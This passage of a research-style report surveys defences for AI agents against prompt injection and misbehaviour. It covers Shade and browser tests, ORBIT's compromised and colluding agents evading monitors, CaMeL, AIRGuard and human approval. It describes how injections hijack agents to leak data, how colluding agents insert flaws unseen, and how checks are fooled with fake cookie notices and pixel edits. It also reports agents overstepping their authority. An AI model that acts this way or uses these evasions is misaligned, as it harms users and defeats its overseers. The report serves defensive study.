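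Anthropic describes the setup as deliberately permissive. Shade trains on the exact scenarios it will later attack, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target's agent is set up. Two hundred attempts on one real target would also give a security team many chances to notice the attack. Anthropic therefore treats the high rates as stress-test results and doesn't expect attackers to match them in practice.

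Still, a real attacker could do better than Shade did in these tests. Shade does not learn from the model under test, and Anthropic doesn't report training it against the probes. Attackers can also practise on their own copies of a public product, where the target company wouldn't see their failed attempts.

### When one safeguard weakens another

Fallback to Opus 4.8 affected the coding tests much more than the browser test, because coding tasks often trigger the classifier for cyber requests. With the first attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests. Attacks succeeded on some of these, but on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered.

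Those zeros may exaggerate how robust Fable 5.1 is. The text of an attack might trigger the classifier's fallback, in which case Fable 5.1 could have answered mainly the requests with the weakest attacks. The stronger attacker also hijacked Opus 5 and Fable 5 directly, so fallback can't explain all of that attacker's success.

Fallback to Opus 4.8 probably explains why Opus 5 seemed to get worse at resisting hijacking between July and September. In July, Anthropic reported that the first attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 without probes and 0.18% with them. In September, the figures were 2.68% and 0.39%. By then, Anthropic had begun to count fallbacks, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 in the September test. In July, the same attacker had succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of attempts.

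A safeguard against misuse therefore seems to have made these agents easier to hijack by handing their work to a weaker model. This effect did not appear in the Gray Swan benchmark, so it depends on the attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Customers who test a model and a guardian separately may not learn how the whole product behaves.

### Probes on a computer screen

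Input probes made much less difference when agents worked through a graphical screen. Shade had 14 such scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts, with or without probes. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded five times without probes, and probes did not lower the success rate. Fable 5 was easier to hijack, but probes reduced the rate only from 2.50% to 1.93%. Probes most clearly helped Sonnet 5 with thinking mode off, lowering the rate from 4.86% to 1.04%.

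The attacker succeeded so rarely against the newest models that a test of this size could easily miss a real benefit. The July results for Opus 4.8 are more informative because the attacker succeeded more often. With thinking on, probes reduced the attacker's success rate from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight. VentureBeat reports that safeguards also reduced the chance of hijacking an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. If that test also had 14 scenarios, the attacker breached 11 without safeguards and eight with them.

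These results make it less likely that probes alone produced the zeros in the browser test, since some attacks in that test also reached the agent through screenshots. The action classifier may have stopped many of them, but this is only an inference because there are no separate results for each layer.

Anthropic argues that combining the two layers helps because an attack has to defeat both independently. The probes let through 20% of otherwise successful attacks on Opus 5 by the stronger Shade, and the classifier missed 5.7% of attempts to send data out in Anthropic's earlier test on synthetic examples. If both rates applied to the same attacks and the failures were independent, about 1.1% (0.20 × 0.057) of those attacks would get past both layers. But an injection disguised as routine office business might get past the probe and also lead to an action that looks routine to the classifier,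 which would make the combined rate higher. The Shade coding tests measured only the probes, so they don't show how much the classifier would have added.

### Compromised and colluding agents

Input probes are of little use once an agent is working for an attacker. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested guardians at that stage using *ORBIT*, a framework they released in September for running attacks and defences on teams of agents. In the main coding experiment, several agents based on GPT-5.4 fixed problems in a shared copy of a real software project. The researchers either gave one agent hostile instructions to slip a security flaw into the code or had agents collude to do so.

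The tests compared four defences. The first was a warning in the agents' system prompt. The second was a monitor that judged each message or tool call without memory of earlier ones, and the third was a guardian that also received the history of the agent it was watching. The monitor and the guardian both ran on GPT-5 Nano, a lightweight model, and blocked anything they scored at 0.5 or more on a suspicion scale from 0 to 1. The fourth was a dual-model design, in which a model without tools reads untrusted content and summarises it for the model that acts.

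| Defence | Compromised agent succeeded (%) | Colluding agents succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 (58–83) | 30 (19–44) |
| Warning in the system prompt | 64 (50–76) | 40 (28–54) |
| Monitor without memory | 12 (6–24) | 30 (19–44) |
| Guardian with history | 12 (6–24) | 34 (22–48) |
| Dual-model design | 48 (35–62) | 24 (14–37) |

Each figure comes from 50 tasks, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The monitor and the guardian each reduced the compromised agent's success by 60 percentage points (46 to 74). Even a 46-point reduction would be large, especially for a guardian much weaker than the agent it watches. The history made no difference, probably because inserting a flaw usually takes a suspicious edit that a guardian can recognise without the history.

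Neither of them measurably helped against collusion. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions can look harmless, and the flaw appears only when the actions are combined. The guardian's memory couldn't solve this because it kept a separate history for each agent. A guardian that could see the whole team's actions might do better, as might one told to look for collusion. ORBIT's detection criteria cover injected instructions and compromised agents, but not collusion.

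The monitor may also have reduced collusion by too little for the experiment to detect. The interval for its effect runs from a 14-point reduction to a 14-point increase, so it could have prevented almost half of the successful collusion. But a 60-point reduction like the one for compromised agents was impossible, because only 30% of collusion attempts succeeded without the monitor. The better comparison is between the monitor's two effects, which differed by 60 points, with an interval of 40 to 80. A second collusion scenario, in which agents shared out software tasks, provided no evidence about defences because the colluding agents gained no advantage even without a defence.

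A defense that worked against one threat could fail against another. In a separate test of misuse, a team based on Qwen3-235B carried out 36% of harmful browser tasks without the warning in the system prompt and 7% with it. The same kind of warning had no measurable effect on the compromised coding agent, whose own instructions were hostile.

### What protection costs

The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of 50 harmless coding tasks (28%). The agents usually recovered by trying another approach. The share of problems they solved fell by 3.5 percentage points, but the interval ranged from a 9-point fall to a 2-point rise, so there may have been no real loss. A false-positive rate alone would exaggerate the harm to the agents' work, though each retry still takes time.

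Hagag and colleagues then raised the score at which the monitor and the guardian blocked an action.

| Blocking threshold | Monitor: attacks succeeded (%) | Monitor: false blocks | Guardian: attacks succeeded (%) | Guardian: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 27 | 12 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 24 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 3 | 32 | 4 |

The false blocks are totals across the 50 harmless tasks. At a threshold of 0.9, the monitor made only three false blocks, but the attack success rate rose to 30%, with an interval of 19 to 44%. Hagag and colleagues say that raising the threshold gives up most of the security gain. This seems too pessimistic, because the attack success rate was still 42 points below the undefended rate, so 70% of the original improvement remained. The middle setting may suit many users because it removed more than half of the false blocks and still kept the attack success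 rate 52 points below the undefended rate. With only 50 tasks per setting, though, the exact trade-off is uncertain.

The dual-model design never blocks an action, but its summaries leave out details that the acting model needs, and the share of problems solved fell by 9.2 percentage points, with an interval of 4.5 to 14. An organisation would see this drop across all its tasks, including the great majority with no attacker. The design also protected the agent less than the monitor did. However, it is mainly meant to keep hostile text away from the acting model, and this experiment put the hostile instructions in the agent's own prompt.

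ORBIT supports indirect prompt injection, but these experiments didn't test it. The compromised agent resembles one that an injection has already taken over, so the results show how well a guardian limits the consequences, not how often an injection would succeed. The researchers also used fixed attacks and warn that this probably makes the defences look better than they are. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and agreed with a human grader on 91% of a sample of 100. Errors at that rate couldn't plausibly explain a 60-point drop, but they could matter for the smaller differences.

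### Attackers who adapt to the guardian

A fixed test measures how well a guardian handles attacks written in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees what the guardian blocks and tries something else. In *The attacker moves second* (2025), which Anthropic cites, Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attackers could get past defences against prompt injection.

Guardians can still reduce the success of adaptive attacks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it published results from a browser test that gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5, and from 13.8% to 1.9% for Sonnet 4.5. The older safeguards had reduced those rates only to 7.6% and 10.8%, so most of the reduction came from improving the safeguards. Even so, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections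 in browser use* called injection "far from a solved problem".

Two tests of auto mode in Claude Code, both from the summer of 2026, show how much the results depend on the test method. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran the first for Anthropic, using 72 injection scenarios that it had kept from Anthropic. According to the account Willison quotes, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Although Anthropic paid for the test, it is better evidence than one in which the developer chooses the scenarios. By the same calculation as before, the true success rate could still be about 0.4% of attempts, or about 4% of scenarios.

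On August 26, Rehberger, an independent security researcher, published working attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that one attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of another succeeded in three of five and four of five. Rehberger notes that these samples are too small to give a general success rate, but they do show that auto mode's failure rate is well above zero for some attacks. If these attacks worked only 0.4% of the time, the chance of three successes in five runs would be less than one in a million.

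Both results can be right, because Trajectory Labs measured how often auto mode failed across a set of scenarios, while Rehberger looked for a way to make it fail. An organisation that mostly meets crude injections on web pages should give more weight to the Trajectory Labs result. Rehberger's result matters more if a skilled attacker might single the organisation out, since that attacker needs only one method that works.

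### Whether browser injection is solved

In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 browser agents succeeded in none of 129 scenarios when auto mode was on. Without auto mode, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time. Anthropic's staff have also encouraged optimism about the Claude Code results. One of them suggested on Twitter that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta", after Willison's name for the combination that lets attackers steal data. Willison wrote that he wanted to believe it.

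Schneier, a security expert, drew the narrower conclusion in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that injection cannot be prevented in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected that the research Schneier linked to was about jailbreaks and did not prove that injection cannot be prevented. The reader accepted that models that process everything as one stream of text may always confuse instructions with data, but argued that other designs might avoid this. OpenAI is closer to Schneier's view and has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

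For someone choosing a browser agent today, evidence about existing guardians matters more than this disagreement about what is possible in principle. Auto mode stopped nearly every attack in two versions of Anthropic's browser test, including about 400 that would otherwise have worked on Opus 4.8. That is a large and useful improvement, but the attacks in the September version had been developed on an older model, and the test gave attackers no chance to adapt to the guardian.

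The coding results suggest that attackers would succeed more often if they adapted to the defense. Better training for the attacker raised its success rate against Opus 5 with probes from 0.39% to 18.21%, with the same model and scenarios. This result may not carry over to browser agents, and the full auto mode might have done better than the probes alone. No published test has trained an attacker like the stronger Shade directly against a browser agent running in auto mode. For now, the evidence supports the claim that auto mode blocks most known attacks on browser agents, but not that it solves the problem.

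There is also little independent evidence about commercial guardians. Anthropic designed the browser test and sells the product being tested. Gray Swan's attacker and Trajectory Labs' scenarios came from outside the company, but Anthropic used or commissioned both and published the results. The ORBIT researchers had no product to sell, but they tested guardians they had built themselves. None of these tests covers the separate guardians that security companies sell.

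### Guardians and goal drift

We found no test of a guardian against gradual goal drift. ORBIT can run scenarios in which agents misbehave without an attacker, but Hagag and colleagues tested their defences only against misuse, compromised agents and collusion. The Shade and browser tests all depend on an injected instruction, so they don't measure how well guardians stop drift.

The closest evidence concerns agents that exceed their authority while trying to help. Anthropic reported that auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 such actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, tested auto mode on tasks that were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had authorised and found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because some harmful changes were file edits that the classifier never reviewed.

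The two miss rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic took its examples from real sessions while the independent study deliberately created difficult cases. Together they suggest that a guardian has more trouble judging an overeager agent than a hijacked one, since an overeager agent's actions are close to what the user asked for. Neither study tested whether a guardian notices an agent's goal changing over a long run.

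Researchers could measure how much guardian agents reduce goal drift with existing simulations. In the stock-market experiments, for example, they could run the same agent with and without a guardian and compare the drift scores. A guardian might be good at blocking purchases that conflict with the goal, but it would have nothing to block when the agent drifts by failing to act.

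## Limiting the harm a hijacked agent can do

Most of the guardians in these tests rely on a model to recognise that something is wrong, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that the model doesn't recognise. Another approach is to assume that some attacks will go unnoticed and limit what the agent can do afterwards. If the inbox assistant can't send anything out once it reads a stranger's message, then however persuasive that message is, the attacker can't use the assistant to steal correspondence.

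In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach because a detector can't guarantee that every attack will fail, even though it forces an attacker to fool two models instead of one. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on today's kind of language model. Once an agent has read untrusted input, they say, that input must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

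The main advantage of detection is that a guardian leaves the agent free to take on any task and change course as it learns more, whereas a restrictive design limits every task, even when there is no attacker. Detection has also improved, and auto mode stopped nearly every attack in Anthropic's browser tests. The choice depends largely on how much damage one missed attack would do and on whether the work is predictable enough for a restrictive design.

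### Six patterns and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, each of which rules out some tasks in exchange for protection.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Developers must foresee every request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | The agent can't add a step because of what it reads |
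| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The task must split into independent pieces |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text | The planner can't react to the text |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before it reads anything untrusted | The program must cover every situation in advance |
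| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The reply can't draw on the removed text |

Suppose a user asks a plan-then-execute assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Before it sees any calendar entries, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and emailing the boss. A hostile entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

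Map-reduce limits what an attacker can do by processing each file separately. For example, an agent looking for this month's invoices can have a separate model look at each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but can't use it to change the answers about other files.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the dual-model pattern, which divides an agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an address in an email, ordinary software stores the address under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can then request a message to VAR1, and the software fills in the address when it makes the call. The pattern depends on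 the privileged model's own instructions being sound, which they weren't in the ORBIT experiment.

### CaMeL

Separating the two models protects the plan but not the data that passes through it, so an injection can still get the quarantined model to return, for example, the wrong address. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this by labeling data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use it as their example of code-then-execute.

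When the user asks for a summary of unread mail, CaMeL's privileged model receives only that request and descriptions of the tools and other trusted parts of its environment. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the messages, has the quarantined model summarise them and shows the user the result. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. Only the quarantined model reads the hostile email. Even if it follows the email's instructions, it can only produce text, which the interpreter treats as the summary. The program has no step that sends or deletes mail, so the assistant can't forward the correspondence to the attacker or drift into deleting newsletters. But the attacker can still make the summary false or incomplete.

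The labels matter when the task involves sending something. Suppose the user asks the assistant to answer the latest email with whatever information the sender wants. If the sender is an attacker, the plan already includes a message to the attacker, and an injection could get the quarantined model to fill it with confidential material. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later extension of CaMeL, each label records where a value came from and who may read it. Before the interpreter sends the reply, a policy checks the labels on the text and on the data used to write it. If the text draws on messages that the recipient may not read, the policy blocks the reply without needing to recognise the injection.

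A program's decisions can reveal information that labels miss. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a program that sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer to a question. Both numbers are public, so they pass the label check, but an injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to prevent this by also labelling values according to the decisions that led to them.

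In its 2025 evaluation on AgentDojo, CaMeL was substantially more secure than several simpler defences, such as marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the resulting drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a larger drop in a later test on the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system the paper introduces. The rival's developers ran CaMeL through their own adapter, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Even so, the result suggests that the size of the drop depends heavily on the setup.

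Planning every step beforehand is harder when an agent works through a screen, because the screen's contents aren't known in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a branch for every situation it could predict, such as a cookie notice. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add steps to the plan, but a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could send the agent down a branch that led to the attacker's website. Policies offer little help here, because what a click does depends on what is on the screen.

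CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applications. An injection in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data. The central agent then put the summary into its instructions to the third agent, which treated them as a trusted request. The third agent's planner read the injection and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

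The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent individually, and 0.0% with separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, but the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models.

### Permissions checked at each action

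Least privilege is a long-standing principle in computer security that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. An assistant that only summarises mail, for instance, needs no permission to send or delete it. Setting these limits by hand takes work. Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs its own configuration.

The guardian AIRGuard derives an agent's permissions from the current task. Outside content can inform an action but never authorise it. AIRGuard translates each proposed tool call into a standard form that records the type of action, its target, its expected effect and the material that prompted it, then checks whether the task covers the action. Permissions for a single step can be narrower than those for the whole task, but never wider. If the user asked for a summary and the agent proposes to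 send an email, AIRGuard can ask the user, isolate the action or block it. A separate risk check can make the decision stricter, but it can't approve an action outside the task.

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on AgentTrap, a benchmark of attacks through add-ons and their helper files. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, AIRGuard reduced the share of 91 attacks that succeeded from 36.3% to 5.5%. The agent completed 84% of 50 harmless tasks, compared with 88% without AIRGuard. On a second benchmark, made up of tasks in fields such as finance and law, completion of harmless tasks fell more, from 90% to 72%.

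Most of AIRGuard's benefit came from enforcing its policy. With GPT-5.4-mini on the second benchmark, putting the policy in the prompt reduced the attack success rate only from 22% to 17%, while enforcing it reduced the rate to 4%. But AIRGuard still depends partly on detecting risky actions. In 11 of the 17 AgentTrap attacks that succeeded against two GPT models, it failed to identify the decisive action as risky.

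Some permissions depend on what the agent has already done. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of actions. One rule requires a customer service agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening an order. Developers write these rules in a small formal language. When the model proposes a tool call, a solver program checks whether the call would break a rule, given the calls the agent has already made. If it would, Agent-C makes the model try again instead of sending the call.

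With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C raised the share of retail and airline tasks in which the agent followed every rule from 77.4% to 100%. Agent-C blocks any call that breaks a rule, so the 100% mainly confirms that the software works. The more informative result is that the agent stayed useful, completing 80.5% of ordinary retail tasks within the rules, up from 76.5%.

The adversary in some of these tasks was a user asking for something forbidden, so the test provides little evidence about injection. It is more relevant to agents that go wrong on their own. Without Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7% of ordinary retail tasks and 30% of ordinary airline tasks.

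### What mathematics can guarantee

A test can show that particular attacks fail, but not that every attack will. Dongol instead proves theorems about a simplified agent combined with a monitor, using Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. The agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted, and the monitor allows or denies each tool call and each attempt to read untrusted content.

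Under the strictest definition of security, nothing the attacker receives may depend on the user's data. Many useful agents would fail this test. For example, if a user wants the agent to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker can get the calendar by requesting one. Dongol therefore compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text.

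Take two possible values of the user's private data, such as two different calendars. An agent leaks this pair if some attacker input produces different visible results for the two values. The agent is "relatively secure" if

leaks(real agent) ⊆ leaks(reference agent)

This means that the reference agent also leaks every pair the real agent leaks. An injection passes if it only gets the assistant to send the calendar, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same information. It fails if it also gets the assistant to send a password reset code, because the reference agent never sends the code.

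The main theorem concerns a "fence", which removes tools from the agent when it first reads untrusted content. If the fence removes every tool an injection could call and never gives them back, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. A fenced inbox assistant could summarise mail but couldn't reply to it. If the fence removes the tools any later, an injection can act in the meantime.

The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, and that neither the private data nor the monitor's responses affect when the model obeys. It allows the attacker to see the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. The agent must act and read untrusted content only through the monitor, and the attacker must not be able to see refusals. Memory that persists between sessions breaks one of these assumptions, as does a browser that the monitor doesn't control.

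The proof does not cover several kinds of attack, including those that delete mail without leaking anything, those that poison tool descriptions, and those that pass between agents. It also does not cover mistakes by the planner, or agents whose model chooses each action as it goes, as in the ordinary agent loop.

The definition has a weakness too. Suppose the assistant's task lets anyone guess a PIN and learn whether the guess was right. For any two PINs, some guess distinguishes them, so an injection that reveals the whole PIN at once still counts as relatively secure. Dongol defines a stricter version that rules this out, and the fence satisfies it. A monitor that denied every action would also be relatively secure, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

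*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a related result about the kind of labels CaMeL uses. Under the calculus's rules, changing data labelled as untrusted can't affect any value that passes a check for trusted data.

### Human approval

Requiring a person's approval also limits the harm a hijacked agent can do, but how much depends on what the person approves. Dongol shows that if the user approves the use of the email tool once, an injection can use that approval to send private data before the intended reply goes out. If the user instead approves an exact recipient and text, the agent can send only that message.

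This protection works only if people read what they approve. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks and each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a normal request. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was comparing them with its own product. Neither point easily explains why refusals fell during a session.

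In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is allowed to send an auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection leads the agent to copy raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what is in the file.

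The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Others saw the exact action, the user's original restriction and an explanation of what the action would do given the earlier steps. They approved 24.2%, but took a median of 33 seconds instead of 16. They also approved slightly fewer harmless requests. Most of the improvement came from the extra information, since a plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%. The study was too small to show that the explanation worked better than the log.

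These volunteers caught far more unsafe requests than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because half the requests they saw were unsafe. In real use, attacks are rare, so people have less reason to stay alert. Some stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files, including 80 that involved automatic approval.

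### Where the limits fail and guardians could help

A fixed plan works only if the planner can foresee the steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to cause few problems for email assistants, because untrusted messages shouldn't determine what the assistant does. That is reasonable when the task is to summarize emails. But if a user asks the assistant to do whatever their manager's latest email requests, the steps are in text that the planner isn't allowed to see. Foerster and colleagues call such tasks a fundamental limitation of these designs. The user could read the email and restate the request, but that makes the assistant much less convenient. The problem is probably worse for coding agents, which often need to read an error message before they can choose the next step.

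An attacker can also do harm while the agent stays within its plan and permissions. The false summary, the altered email to the boss and the urgent email marked as read can all result from actions the task allows.

Agent-C guarantees only that the agent follows the rules as written. Enforcement can't correct bad rules, and users may find it hard to write good ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set rules for broad categories of action, and 114 of their 140 rules told the agent to ask each time. Under these policies, agents took 148 actions that went beyond the task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. Some categories contained both necessary and excessive actions, so a rule that always allowed or always blocked the category couldn't have stopped the excessive actions without also blocking useful work.

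A guardian could check what these designs don't. Before the agent starts, it could compare the plan with the user's request, and later it could check the content of outgoing messages. It would have fewer actions to judge, because the design would already rule out many dangerous ones. It could also use the design's records. In the auditor example, the guardian needs to know that the file came from raw invoices, and CaMeL's labels provide this kind of information. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces the origin of files in this way. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

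These checks can fail too. Foerster and colleagues tried two checks to protect their computer-use agent and built an attack on each. One check compared the screenshot with the web page's underlying code. They used a fake cookie notice to get past it, since attackers can write misleading code as well as misleading text. The other check asked a second model to confirm what the first had found. For this one, they made small changes to an advertisement's pixels to make the first model's answer look plausible to the second.
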